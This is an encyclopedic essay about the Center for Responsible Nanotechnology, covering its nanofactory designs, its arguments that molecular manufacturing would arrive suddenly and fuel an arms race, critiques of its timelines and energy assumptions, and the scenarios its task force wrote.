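# The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and the Expected Arms Race over Nanofactories

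## The think tank and the technology it feared

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a small American think tank, in December 2002. It studied the social and military consequences of molecular manufacturing, a technology not yet built that would make products by guiding molecules into planned positions under computer control. Phoenix and Treder expected it to take the form of a nanofactory, a self-contained machine perhaps the size of a microwave oven that could make laptops, cars, weapons and more nanofactories. They thought such machines might be only years away, and they wanted governments to decide how to handle them before the first one worked.

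In its founding announcement, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2003) introduced Treder as a manager from the technology and communications business and Phoenix as an inventor and author. Treder ran the organisation from New York. Phoenix, who had a master's degree in computer science from Stanford and had worked as a software engineer, directed its research from Arizona. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Voices from the grass roots call for responsible nano policy* (2003), the two knew each other from email and had not yet met that May. About a year earlier, Phoenix had sent Treder his research on how fast molecular manufacturing might develop, and Treder had replied with the subject line "Holy hell!"

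CRN was an affiliate of World Care, an international charity. The founders told Cascio (2006), in *Revolution in a Box*, that it had no paid positions and that they gave it the time they would otherwise have spent on paying careers. Its money came from small grants and individual donors. An encyclopedia entry, *Center for Responsible Nanotechnology*, lists CRN's audiences as journalists, business leaders, policymakers and the general public, and CRN reached them fairly well for a group of two. It gave a presentation at the US Environmental Protection Agency. In August 2005 it convened a task force of more than 60 people, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the novelist David Brin and the inventor Ray Kurzweil (IEET, *Treder Forms Task Force to Study Societal Implications of Nanotech*, 2005). Members wrote about twenty essays on what worried them most.

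The organisation faded after 2008. Treder left after six years as executive director to become managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), another think tank. Hughes (2011), in *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012*, announced that Treder was giving up that post too. Phoenix still used the title of CRN's research director in 2014, when he spoke to the charity evaluator GiveWell. A year later, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* listed CRN among the few non-profit groups in the field and gave its revenue and assets as "not available".

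### How a nanofactory would work

Most of what companies and laboratories call nanotechnology has little to do with molecular manufacturing, CRN's subject. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative applies the word to work on matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of three or four atoms. This definition includes materials such as carbon nanotubes, which cannot be programmed to build anything. Treder wrote in *Briefing Document* that most nanoscale technologies use big machines to make small products, while in molecular manufacturing the machines themselves are tiny. CRN regarded the toxicity of nanoparticles, the usual worry about nanotechnology, as a real but lesser problem.

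The older meaning goes back to the engineer K. Eric Drexler. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", robots the size of bacteria that would join molecules into products and could copy themselves. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he placed the machinery inside a factory instead. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) repeats that book's claim that a tabletop factory could duplicate itself in an hour.

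The whole scheme depends on mechanochemistry, which means making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanical motion. CRN's introductory text, which survives in a copy titled *A Basic definition* (2010), explains the basic operation. An atom starts out attached to a "tool tip", a molecule at the end of a tiny mechanical arm, which carries it to a chosen spot on a surface. If the atom bonds more strongly to the surface than to the tip, it transfers when the two come close enough. This happens in a vacuum so that water molecules don't jostle the parts. The reaction itself is ordinary, and the novelty is that a computer chooses where it happens, so that a handful of reactions, repeated at different sites, can build many different shapes.

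A fabricator is the molecular-scale machine that performs these operations. In an interview with Rawstern (2003), *All About Bootstrapping*, Phoenix compared it to an enzyme, except that an enzyme's single function is built into its structure, while a fabricator receives instructions from outside. A fabricator is simpler than Drexler's assembler, which was to carry its own computer. In a nanofactory, one computer could run several thousand fabricators.

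A single fabricator is too slow to make anything a person could hold. Phoenix (2003) calculated in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that, at a million atoms per second, one gram of product would take more than a billion years. (A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, which would take 5 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or some 1.6 billion years.) A nanofactory would need enormous numbers of fabricators working at once and a way to join their output.

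In Phoenix's design, each fabricator makes one nanoblock per production cycle. A nanoblock is a cube about 200 nanometres wide, roughly the size of the fabricator itself, and can hold a processor equivalent to Intel's 8086, a chip of the late 1970s. Machinery in the factory then joins eight nanoblocks into a cube twice as wide and repeats this with each larger size, a process called convergent assembly. Because each round doubles the width, it takes about eighteen rounds to get from 200 nanometres to five centimetres. A factory one metre across would take hours to complete a cycle and would deliver eight five-centimetre blocks, containing more than a hundred quadrillion nanoblocks in total.

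Phoenix imagined goods that come out folded and then open like a pop-up book or inflate like an air mattress, so a factory could make things larger than itself. He proposed building parts as shapes filled with ordinary diamond lattice, generally with no mechanical feature smaller than about a nanometre, so that engineers would not have to invent new chemistry for every gear. The founders told Cascio that food was a poor candidate for early production, partly because loose water molecules would clog the machinery.

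Phoenix's factory design assumed a working fabricator, though he acknowledged that no complete design for one existed, or even a complete set of its parameters. He argued that, given a fabricator, the rest of the factory required only engineering that people already understood. Critics questioned whether a fabricator could be built. George Whitesides, a chemist at Harvard, told Semiconductor Digest that claims of early nanofactories were "nonsense" and that assemblers might be impossible for a long time, perhaps forever. James Von Ehr, whose company Zyvex was trying to develop the technology, thought it difficult but feasible, and a decade or more away. Nobody has yet achieved molecular manufacturing in the general form CRN meant.

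### The six founding statements

Early in 2003 CRN published the positions on which it meant to work. Treder (2008), in *CRN at Five Years Old*, went back over them one at a time. In substance they were:

1. Effective use of nanotechnology can benefit everyone.
2. Unwise use can be very dangerous.
3. People can use nanofactories safely.
4. Nobody can prevent nanotechnology, so wise use will need careful study.
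5. Effective use will need intelligent and prudent policy.
6. The situation is urgent, because nanofactories may arrive within a decade.

"Nanotechnology" here has Drexler's meaning. Treder still stood by all six in 2008, though with varying confidence. He read the first as a warning that the benefits would not spread fairly by themselves, and recognised this as an old dispute about the state and the market. The second had brought CRN most of its attention. It rested on the view that some worldwide restrictions would probably be necessary, and he conceded that there was nothing close to agreement on that. On the third, he reported that audiences nearly always liked the idea of distributing nanofactories widely with built-in technical limits, but said that designing such a system would be far from easy.

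Treder conceded the most on the fifth. CRN had argued that a laissez-faire approach was too dangerous and that governments must have their administrative systems in place before the technology was complete. By 2008 he was open to the possibility that loosely networked solutions would work better than top-down rules, and he called the demand for policy in advance "arguably unachievable".

As Treder saw, the importance of the other statements depends on the sixth. Without urgency, they are only of academic interest, at least for a long while. CRN had by then moved its forecast back about five years. Treder was encouraged because he thought CRN and its allies "apparently have won the argument" over feasibility. That was premature, since GiveWell reviewed the subject in June 2015 and found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was feasible even in principle, and considerable scepticism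 in some quarters.

### Between relinquishment and resignation

CRN rejected both relinquishment, which meant giving up the technology, and resignation, which meant giving up on managing it. In the interview with Cascio, the founders said molecular manufacturing should go ahead "as fast as it can be done safely and responsibly". They favoured speed because they thought the technology risky. They believed that someone would develop it anyway, and that the realistic alternative to responsible development was irresponsible development by someone else.

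By "responsible" they meant preventing a new arms race, keeping any one nation, bloc or company from holding a monopoly, sharing the benefits widely, regulating environmental effects worldwide, and guarding against economic collapse and the suffering it would bring. The precautionary principle holds that lack of certainty is no excuse for ignoring a possible harm. They rejected its strict form, which they described as forbidding any action that might pose a risk, because it ignores the risks of doing nothing. They accepted an "active" form, which tells people to look for the least risky feasible course and take responsibility for what follows.

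They opposed a ban because, they argued, somebody would develop the technology anyway, and its benefits, from cheap clean manufacturing to medicine, were too valuable to give up. When the campaigning organisation ETC Group called for a moratorium, CRN replied in a statement carried by Nanotechnology Now that a global shutdown would drive research underground and could create a dangerous black market.

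The first part is weaker than it looks. As evidence that a ban must fail, *A Basic definition* cites the thriving nanotechnology programmes of China, Japan and other Asian countries, and progress in enabling tools such as scanning-probe microscopes. But it also says that much of the work called nanotechnology is not nanotechnology in the original sense, so a large national programme in nanomaterials is little evidence of how many people are trying to build a fabricator. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix put spending on nanotechnology in the original sense at about $1 million a year, assuming no secret project. An effort that small might be easier to discourage than CRN supposed, though it would also be easier to hide.

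The second and fourth statements are also in some tension, because if nobody can prevent nanofactories, it is unclear how anyone could restrict them worldwide. Phoenix and Treder answered that a ban would create a market for illicit machines, since everyone would still want the goods. A restricted nanofactory, available to all, would satisfy most of that demand and leave fewer people with a reason to develop their own. This seems plausible for households and businesses, but it does less to explain why a government that wanted forbidden weapons would be content with the approved model.

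CRN worried mainly about governments and their weapons, and much less about "grey goo," the danger most people associated with the subject. In that scenario, from *Engines of Creation*, tiny self-copying machines escape and consume the living world. CRN considered it physically possible but a poor guide to policy. Its *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003) pointed out that a goo robot would have to survive outdoors, move about, turn whatever it found into raw material and power, and carry a computer holding its own blueprint. A nanofactory needs none of those abilities, so nobody would create goo by accident while building one. Phoenix and Drexler made the same case in a 2004 paper, and the announcement, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), compares an arm taken out of such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. Goo would take deliberate and difficult engineering.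 Someone with a nanofactory could much sooner make powerful weapons that do not copy themselves, in unprecedented quantity and with an obvious motive. Treder summarized the concern in *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*: "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might." Phoenix told GiveWell in 2014 that someone would probably try to make grey goo eventually, but it remained the lesser concern.

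CRN then made four claims. First, nanofactories would arrive suddenly, with only months between the first working fabricator and machines in quantity. Second, states that had them, or feared that others did, would enter an arms race less stable than the nuclear one. Third, nanofactories that build only approved designs would provide a technical remedy. Fourth, enforcing that restriction everywhere would require international administration, since a single unrestricted machine could supply copies to anyone. The later claims depend heavily on the first. If the machines came gradually, governments would have time to respond, which CRN thought they would lack, and rivals would have less reason to fear a sudden lead. Nanofactory weapons would still be dangerous, but much of the case for building a worldwide authority before anyone had seen a fabricator work would be gone.

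## Why CRN expected nanofactories to arrive suddenly

CRN expected nanofactories to arrive soon after the first fabricator, but its forecast did not specify when that fabricator would be built. In the sequence Phoenix described, somebody builds a fabricator, a machine that can place molecules under computer control. It copies itself, and the copies form a factory that engineers have already designed. That factory makes more factories, whose owners use them to make products from ready-made blocks. In *Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning* (2003), an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix claimed that a complete nanofactory and its products might follow the first fabricator "in well under a year". He told Rawstern that the step would take "another three months or so".

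### From one fabricator to a factory

How fast a machine can copy itself depends largely on its size. *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix 2005) compares tools by how long each takes to make its own mass of product. A tool a tenth as long has a thousandth of the mass, and it can work about ten times as fast because its parts travel shorter distances. It therefore makes its own mass in about one ten-thousandth of the time. In general, productivity relative to mass scales as 1/L⁴ for a tool of length L.

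A scanning probe microscope, which senses and moves atoms with a fine tip, might weigh two kilograms and place ten carbon atoms a second. At that rate, it would need some 300 million billion years to place its own mass. Shrinking it a million times, to 100 nanometres, would cut the time by a factor of 10²⁴. Phoenix put the new time at 100 seconds, though his own figures give closer to ten. He thought that even a machine that took 10,000 seconds, just under three hours, would be a very worthwhile technology, and noted that an inkjet printer takes about that long to print its weight in ink.

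Phoenix also pointed to living cells as natural machines that copy themselves, but Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), an essay about self-copying space probes, objects that a cell needs no vacuum and no parts made to fine tolerances, and that it discards most of its offspring. Life gave up precision in order to replicate, which a fabricator cannot do. Working from an assembler design by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, Phoenix concluded that the machine could make no more than one error in 25 million operations, and probably nearer one in a billion. He assumed that anyone with a working fabricator would already have met that standard. According to the Foresight Institute's *limited expensive nanofactories*, CRN compared the complexity of an assembler to that of the Space Shuttle. Much of the difficulty, including whether the chemistry works at all, therefore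 comes before the starting point of CRN's timeline.

Phoenix worked out the next steps in his 2003 factory design. Technicians would lay the first fabricator on a surface, attach carbon nanotubes to supply power, and feed it through glass needles about 30 nanometres wide. The fabricator would build two copies of itself inside its casing and join them side by side in a shared casing, making a device with twice its output. That device would build another with twice its own output, and so on. Later devices would unfold to full size after leaving the one that built them. Twelve doublings would give a sheet of 4,096 fabricators. The sheet would make the first production module, a box about 16 micrometres across that holds several thousand fabricators and their computer. Another 44 doublings would give about 18 trillion modules, enough for a tabletop factory.

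Phoenix measured time in product cycles, each the time a fabricator takes to make one nanoblock. The first twelve doublings take two cycles each, and the production module takes three. The last 44 doublings take at least five each, because by then the factory contains walls, computers and spare parts that don't build anything. The total is at least 247 cycles, and Phoenix allowed between 250 and 300. At three hours a cycle, he put the minimum at about 40 days, "if every design works correctly the first time".

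Phoenix called his three-hour estimate "plausible, though not defensible". He based it on Merkle's calculation that an assembler would need 28 hours to place a billion atoms. That assembler received its instructions as pressure pulses through a liquid, which limited its speed, and Merkle calculated that the same mechanism could work ten times faster without that restriction. The later steps scale with the three-hour figure, so a fabricator ten times slower would push the minimum past a year, not counting time to correct mistakes.

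### Designing the factory in advance

Engineers could not design some sixty successive devices in forty days, so they would need finished plans on the day the first fabricator works. Phoenix thought they could have these plans ready. The factory is mechanical apart from the fabricator, and engineers can simulate mechanical parts with some confidence. The design is also extremely repetitive, with identical production modules and the same joining work at most of the larger stages. Phoenix avoided sensors and feedback almost entirely, so engineers could control quadrillions of fabricators by controlling one and repeating the instructions. Separate teams could design the blocks and the factory at the same time.

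Ted Kaehler had argued in 1996 that the need to test every new product and technique would prevent a sudden disruption. Phoenix, answering Kaehler and others, replied that most of the sixty devices would need little new engineering or testing. Because each one would take hours or days to build, he expected debugging to be more like software work than mechanical engineering.

In September 2004, a blogger posting as selenite0, whom Phoenix called Karl, reviewed the design. Karl thought the basic scheme could work but the schedule could not, and that nobody could start developing the factory until the first fabricator was finished. Phoenix answered that engineers could use simulations to learn the fabricator's mechanical properties within limits, and build in a margin for the rest. Karl replied that simulations can't identify "unknown unknowns", which he said are always the biggest problem in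 a new technology. He expected contaminants in the feedstock, reactive molecules leaking into the vacuum, and fragments breaking off experimental products.

The schedule depends heavily on which side of this disagreement is right. If each of the sixty devices needed one week of diagnosis and redesign, the work would take more than a year longer. Phoenix's case is persuasive for the last 44 doublings, which mostly enlarge a structure that already works. It is less persuasive for the early ones, in which the first computer, cranes and cooling channels all have to work. He also conceded that faults could be hard to find, because engineers may have great difficulty inspecting the inside of such a device. Diagnosis could therefore take a month, even for a device built in three hours.

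Materials are a further difficulty. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* objects that almost none of the many possible materials are strong enough for the machinery nanofactory designers have in mind. Phoenix's plans assume diamond. If the first fabricator worked in a softer material, most of the prepared plans would be useless, and engineers would have to start again or use the soft machine to build a hard one.

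Phoenix told Karl that even a year was too little time to make policy, so CRN's conclusion would hold even if the bootstrapping took several times longer than 40 days. A delay of ten years would undermine it, and a wrong material or an unreliable fabricator could cause such a delay.

### Broken parts, power and heat

Background radiation would constantly damage a nanofactory. Phoenix used Drexler's estimate that a cubic micrometre of small moving parts has up to a 3 per cent chance of damage in a year. A tabletop factory would have more than 10¹⁷ fabricators, so radiation would spoil the work of about ten billion of them in each three-hour cycle.

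Phoenix added spares so that the factory could keep working when fabricators failed. It has nine fabricators for every eight it needs, nine of these groups for every eight it needs, and so on for four levels. A group fails only if at least two of its nine units fail, which has a probability of about 36q² if each unit fails with probability q. Phoenix put the yearly failure rate of a single fabricator at 0.00024, which gives a rate of about two in a million for a group of nine, 1.5 in ten billion at the next level, and less than one in 10¹⁷ at the level after that. The spares add about 60 per cent to the mass of the fabricators.

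By the same arithmetic, once single units fail more than about 3 per cent of the time, a group of nine is less reliable than one unit, and each added level lowers reliability further. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle 2004), which describes Phoenix's factory at length, also discusses assembly systems that discard faulty parts. It reports a warning from the researcher Tad Hogg that such systems typically have a fairly abrupt threshold, beyond which they produce very little finished product. A first fabricator could therefore work well enough for a laboratory demonstration and still be far too unreliable for a factory.

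Phoenix assumed that a nanofactory would use 10⁻¹⁷ joules for each atom in its product. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so making it would take 5 × 10⁸ joules, or about 140 kilowatt-hours. A factory that made four kilograms in three hours would have to remove nearly 200 kilowatts of heat from about half a cubic metre. A hundred electric room heaters give off about as much. Phoenix proposed a coolant full of tiny ice capsules. A flow of less than two litres a second would carry the heat away, and a separate plant would refreeze the capsules.

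The factory itself weighs 9.4 kilograms by his conservative count. It could make that mass in two or three cycles, and Phoenix added another cycle to replace blocks that radiation had spoiled. A copy would then take three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours. (His overview gives fifteen hours, while Freitas and Merkle give twelve.)

Karl's best objection was that a new nanofactory is useless without its power supply and cooling unit, so those have to be copied too. Phoenix had told him that the factory would draw about 200 kilowatts and need a "rather large cooling plant", whose mass Phoenix had not calculated, and that thousands of nanofactories would need a new source of power. These were large concessions, because Phoenix's estimate of duplication time covered only the factory itself. Karl expected the factory to account for only a small part of the copying time.

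### A billion factories in thirty days

Suppose one factory takes a full day to copy itself, which is slower than Phoenix estimated, and every copy starts work at once. The number of factories doubles each day, reaching 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, after 30 days. Treder and Phoenix used this example in a 2007 book chapter and noted that it would mean one factory for every household in the world. *Molecular Manufacturing: Social and Ethical Considerations* recounts the example and calls it "probably quite extreme".

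The calculation fails because half of the factories appear on the last day, when someone would have to supply power, feedstock, cooling and space for 537 million new machines. Phoenix estimated the energy needed, including cooling, at 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. An eight-kilogram factory would therefore take 2,000 kilowatt-hours, and a one-gigawatt power station could support about 12,000 new factories a day. The thirtieth day would require about 45,000 such stations, several times the world's generating capacity.

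Once power runs short, the number of factories stops doubling and grows by a fixed amount each day. The table applies Phoenix's figure of 12,000 factories a day per gigawatt to a project that starts with one factory and a one-day doubling time.

| Power reserved for copying | Last day of full doubling | Factories after 30 days | Time to reach one billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | None | 1.07 billion | 30 days |
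| 1 gigawatt | Day 14 | 208,000 | More than 220 years |
| 100 gigawatts | Day 21 | 12.9 million | 2.3 years |
| 1,000 gigawatts | Day 24 | 89 million | 3.5 months |

Phoenix wrote that, if feedstock were easy enough to make, building factories for the world's population might take "a few months". That estimate fits the bottom row, and it would mean devoting the equivalent of a thousand large power stations solely to the work. A writer for the Foresight Institute went further and guessed that a nanofactory would put its owners within a month of replacing the Earth's entire infrastructure, but Phoenix's energy figures don't support that.

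Nanofactories might build their own power supply. Phoenix thought that a lightweight solar collector could collect as much energy within a few days as it took to make, and that four square miles of collectors would yield a gigawatt. Power could then grow exponentially too, though this delay would make it grow more slowly than the number of factories. Land would eventually limit this growth. Powering the thirtieth day of copying would take about 180,000 square miles of collectors, more than the area of California, and someone would have to clear the land and connect them.

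Heat would be a problem for individual sites long before it became one for a whole country. Phoenix suggested that people could use a nanofactory at home if they ran it slowly. A house that could spare ten kilowatts would need 200 hours, or more than eight days, to make one copy. At that pace, thirty doublings would take about eight months.

Feedstock could run short before any of this. Carbon and hydrogen are plentiful, and a billion factories would contain only about eight million tonnes of material, but the fabricators need specific molecules dissolved in a fluid, and nobody has established which ones. Phoenix noted that ultrapure complex chemicals may cost thousands of dollars a gram. At $1,000 a gram, the material for one factory would cost $8 million. He expected the fabricators to use small, simple molecules and do the final purification themselves, which would lower the price, but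 he declined to give a figure without a fabricator design. If chemical plants could deliver only one tonne a day, that would be enough to build 125 factories a day, and the number of factories could no longer keep doubling after a week.

Of the limits for which Phoenix gave figures, energy would slow the doubling first, after about two weeks for a project with one large power station. Feedstock might slow it sooner, but he had no figure for that. Two hundred thousand nanofactories in a month would still be very sudden. The limits do affect who could build that many, because someone with a national grid and a chemical industry could keep doubling for much longer than a small group with one stolen machine.

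### Products from ready-made blocks

Nanofactories alone would not change much if every product still took years to design. To shorten design, Phoenix proposed a small library of tested nanoblocks. One block might be solid diamond, another might hold motors, and a third might hold part of a computer. A designer would fill a shape with these blocks and ignore the chemistry, much as programmers use standard libraries without thinking about transistors. Repetition would save most of the design effort, since an engineer could design a network of a billion computers by designing one and copying it.

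Phoenix illustrated the effect on testing with two kinds of computer chip. A custom chip takes several months and thousands of dollars to make and may be useless if it contains an error, so its designers often spend months simulating it. An engineer can change a programmable chip in seconds, so its designers may skip formal simulation, try the chip, and fix whatever goes wrong. Phoenix expected nanofactory products to be more like the programmable chip, since a prototype might take a day or less. He admitted that products as complex as modern software would probably have about as many bugs.

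Quick prototypes remove only one of the delays in product development. An aircraft maker would still have to test whether a wing lasts twenty years, and a surgeon would still have to find out whether an implant harms the patient. The claim is more convincing for displays, computers and simple household goods, where failures do little harm and tests are short.

Phoenix also expected the products to be very cheap. He told Karl that automating the last 1 per cent of the copying process would cut the cost of each feature at least a thousandfold. Karl replied that the early products would not be competitive at all, because conventional factories can use whatever elements suit the job and have long experience. He called the first self-copying system an "existence proof" that would become useful only after some time on the learning curve. Phoenix's argument is strong if the copying needs no human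 work. As long as technicians must install cooling plants, prepare feedstock and clear jams, the last 1 per cent has not been automated and costs stay much higher.

### Falling costs and many developers

CRN expected the cost of building the first fabricator to fall even if nobody was trying to build one. Computers for simulating reactions, microscopes and methods of making small structures would all improve because other industries wanted them. In his article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix estimated that a successful programme begun in 2003 might need billions of dollars and several years. A decade later it might need only $100 million, which many companies and countries could afford. If nobody had succeeded by then, he expected laboratories around the world to do so at about the same time, and thought the result would be "almost impossible to control".

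On this view, waiting would give policymakers more time but leave them with many more developers to deal with. An early project would be so expensive that only a great power or a group of states could pay for it, so other governments would be dealing with a few known parties.

The predicted fall in cost from billions of dollars to $100 million in ten years was not based on a measured trend. Both the $100 million and the ten years appeared a year earlier in an essay by Phoenix (2002), *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast*. He assumed that no company would begin until $100 million was reasonably sure to bring success within three years. He guessed that this would happen in ten years, a number he said he had pulled "out of the air". The general direction is credible, since the tools were improving.

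Phoenix mainly argued in the essay that nobody could give a sensible timeline for an assembler. He thought the date depended more on politics than on technology. If the wrong people believed assemblers were impossible, the research might be delayed for decades, while a determined government could move much faster. If no one tried to build one, it would not exist until building it was nearly trivial, perhaps the subject of a good doctoral thesis. Unexpected inventions in other fields would change the difficulty, and he predicted that the essay would be out of date within three years. A government could also hide an assembler project more easily than a nuclear one, since it would need neither uranium nor special buildings. To detect such a project, he suggested watching for a country's best roboticists to stop publishing.

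Despite these doubts, he gave a timeline, with guesses ranging from under ten years to thirty. The case for suddenness depends less on these guesses than on the reasons for distrusting them. If governments could not foresee the first fabricator and might not hear of it once it was built, they could not safely wait for it before starting to plan.

However, the cost argument is in tension with the idea of a single leap. The price can fall to $100 million only if other people have already solved most of the problems, and by then many laboratories would have good molecular tools and probably some products to sell. The final step could still be quick, but it would surprise fewer people.

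### Stages, and whether they hide the last jump

By 2005 Phoenix was describing the development of molecular manufacturing as "an incremental process from today's capabilities", and divided it into three stages in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, an earlier version of which CRN had presented to a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. In basic molecular manufacturing, a computer directs the assembly of precise molecules, which are useful for sensors and research tools. In exponential molecular manufacturing, the tools build more tools, making materials, medicines and computer parts available in quantity. Nanofactories belong to the third stage, integrated molecular manufacturing, which joins the output into large products.

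Phoenix thought researchers had almost reached the basic stage. Liao and Seeman had made a programmable DNA machine that could assemble different DNA strands, and Oyabu and colleagues had used purely mechanical force to remove and replace single silicon atoms. Phoenix thought machines might build with folding polymers in water or solids assembled in a liquid, as well as with diamond in a vacuum. He considered a self-copying polymer system a fairly small step from existing work.

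The staged path is more gradual than the 2003 plans, which start with a fabricator that already works in diamond, copies itself, and is reliable enough for a factory. On the staged path, these abilities could arrive years apart. A polymer machine that copied itself would be a great achievement, but it could not build the factory in the 2003 plans because its products would be made of the wrong material. It might instead help build a small vacuum tool, which would need further development of its own. Each stage would also have customers and published results that governments could observe.

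The stages do not slow the last step, though. Once a group had reliable diamond fabricators that could copy themselves, the 247 cycles would take as long as before, and its engineers would have better simulations and more practice from the earlier stages. Phoenix made this point in the press release that Treder (2005) issued with the paper, *Molecular Manufacturing: Step by Step*, saying that early success "could lead to surprisingly rapid development" of the advanced stages. He added that the most dangerous results depended on the most advanced stage.

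Whether nanofactories arrive gradually therefore depends a good deal on who builds them. In a 2014 conversation with GiveWell, Phoenix described a public community of academics and hobbyists who would develop the technology piece by piece, giving society time to adjust, though he didn't expect this route to produce a nanofactory soon (Open Philanthropy, 2014). He also described a secret project, whose scientists might drop out of ordinary research without outsiders noticing. Such a project could pass through the same stages as the public one, but outsiders wouldn't see them.

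Even visible stages may not give enough warning. Karl had suggested that simpler molecular machines would show people what was coming. Phoenix hoped so, but told him in 2004 that he expected people instead to get used to the pace of the early products and assume that change could not come any faster.

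## What CRN wanted studied, when it expected nanofactories, and what happened

Phoenix doubted that people would recognise the warning signs, so CRN wanted them to start preparing before any appeared. It published a research agenda, *Thirty Essential Nanotechnology Studies*, and later organised essays and scenarios to get some of the work started. The work was urgent only if nanofactories were coming soon. CRN gave dates for their arrival, the last of which was 2025, but nobody has built one.

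### Thirty studies at once

CRN sorted the studies into five groups. *Nanotechnology*, an entry in MERLOT's catalogue of teaching materials, lists them as fundamental theory, possible technological capabilities, bootstrapping, product capabilities and policy. The early studies address whether mechanically guided chemistry could support a manufacturing technology, and how systems based on diamond, proteins or DNA would compare. Later ones concern how fast development costs would fall, what the products would cost and how quickly engineers could design them. The policy studies cover military power, the economy, civil liberties and ways to limit the spread of nanofactories.

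CRN already had provisional views on many of these questions. It thought mechanically guided chemistry would work, and expected development to become affordable for many companies and countries. In its statement of aims, reprinted in Rawstern's *MNT* in early 2005, CRN described machines thousands of times more powerful than existing devices and hundreds of times cheaper. It also believed some restrictions would have to apply worldwide. Together, these views led CRN to expect a crisis, which was why it was in a hurry.

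Phoenix was more tentative about the engineering. In *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, he wrote that researchers would have to establish how much effort each possible route required, how much the resulting system could make and at what cost, and how well its products would perform. He also wanted them to find out how small a mechanical part could be before heat or quantum effects made it useless. He wrote that nobody had yet studied how to design such parts to work reliably despite random motion and sticky surfaces. This was a large gap, because critics of nanofactories were making much the same point.

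CRN wanted all thirty studies to run in parallel because it thought there was no time to follow the natural order, which would be to settle the theory, then work out what the machines could do, and only then make policy. In *Does 10% = Halfway?*, Treder (2005) listed what people had to do before nanofactories arrived: understand the risks, make policy, and design and create institutions, including slow-moving international ones. He thought this "could easily take twenty years", while the technology could arrive in ten or fifteen. On those figures, the work would finish five to ten years late even if it started immediately.

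The drawback is that policy researchers would have to guess at the results of the technical studies. For example, inspectors might cope with a machine that takes a year to copy itself but not with one that takes a day. Researchers could work with a range of assumptions, and the effort would have been small compared with the harm of being caught unprepared. It was harder to find anyone willing to pay for policy research on a machine that many scientists thought impossible.

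Companies and campaigners were instead asking for money to study the toxicity of nanoparticles. Treder agreed that governments should study it, but said that spending 10 per cent of their nanotechnology budgets this way would meet less than half of the need, since none of the money would go to molecular manufacturing. The American public was, if anything, closer to CRN's view. In a 2004 survey by North Carolina State University, three of the four leading risks were economic disruption, arms races and loss of privacy, and the other was inhaling nanoparticles.

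CRN did some of the work itself. It set up a website where researchers could compare results, and it coordinated student projects. The Foresight Institute's *Moving closer to real molecular manufacturing* reports that NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts gave CRN a grant for a technical study, in which Phoenix described a simpler way to develop molecular manufacturing from existing technology. There is no sign that any government took up the full programme.

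### The essays and the eight scenarios

The founders told Cascio that CRN hoped its task force would produce comprehensive recommendations for the safe use of nanofactories. The essays were the task force's first project. According to CRN's announcement, *Nanotechnology analysis* (2006), the peer-reviewed Basel journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* agreed to publish the essays, and Kurzweil contributed one and hosted an online discussion of the collection.

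The Foresight Institute's *Eleven new nanotech essays from CRN* lists essays by Steve Burgess on the economics of abundance, Don Maclurcan on developing countries, Brian Wang on military uses, Deborah Osborne on crime and Michael Vassar on commercial development. It also lists two essays by Robert Freitas, one on the economic effects of a personal nanofactory and the other on freedom. Almost all these titles concern what would follow once somebody had a nanofactory. The essays therefore covered part of the policy group of the thirty studies, but could do little to persuade readers who doubted that the machine would ever exist.

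In 2007 CRN tried writing fiction about nanofactories. According to its *Nano Tomorrows*, it recruited more than 50 potential collaborators from six continents and held "virtual workshops" over several months by conference call, internet chat and shared documents. The final list of participants has 30 names. Their only instruction was to assume that nanofactories would arrive no later than 2022. CRN called a fifteen-year time frame "arguably optimistic" but not outrageous, and stressed that the results were not predictions.

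The group finished eight scenarios, which differ in form as well as in who develops the technology and what else is happening in the world. Nanowerk, a nanotechnology website that published them all, lists one about hobbyists with self-copying 3D printers, one about Singapore's water supply, and one in which the climate warms much faster than scientists expected. Another is written as a presidential commission's report, and another as extracts from a journalist's notebook. CRN wanted readers to compare them, because a policy that works well in one scenario may be dangerous in another.

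The first, in Nanowerk's *Secret military nanotechnology development* (2007), begins with cheap 3D printers. In 2011 insurgents in Afghanistan use printed drones to attack an American base. Three years later, attackers use hundreds of similar drones to spread a virulent influenza in four American cities. A few thousand people die. Congress passes a Fabrication and Bioterror Act, which forces printer manufacturers to install monitoring software and strictly controls biology laboratories. The president also starts a secret project to develop molecular manufacturing for military and intelligence use.

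The project has a working facility in February 2017 and spends over a year testing it. In April 2018 it starts making surveillance sensors and aerospace weapons, taking about six weeks from design proposal to deployment. To keep the capability secret, the president forbids any use that might reveal it unless the strategic gain is large enough. In 2019 the government scatters millions of tiny surveillance devices across the United States, many disguised as the radio tags on consumer goods.

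The Chinese military has been running a project since 2012, but the CIA has found no evidence of it. The project succeeds in early 2020. That August, China disarms North Korea in a "Six-Minute War", using swarms of small drones to destroy its missiles before they can launch. In January 2021 hackers in Texas find American surveillance devices on cereal boxes, and the president, facing threats of impeachment, admits the programme exists.

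There is less of an arms race here than CRN's other writing suggests. The two countries work for years without knowing about each other's projects, and the United States gains little from its lead of almost three years because the president will not use it openly. Secrecy also delays the Chinese project. The new law closes dozens of community workshops while both military programmes continue, so a government that copied it would restrict the people least likely to start a war.

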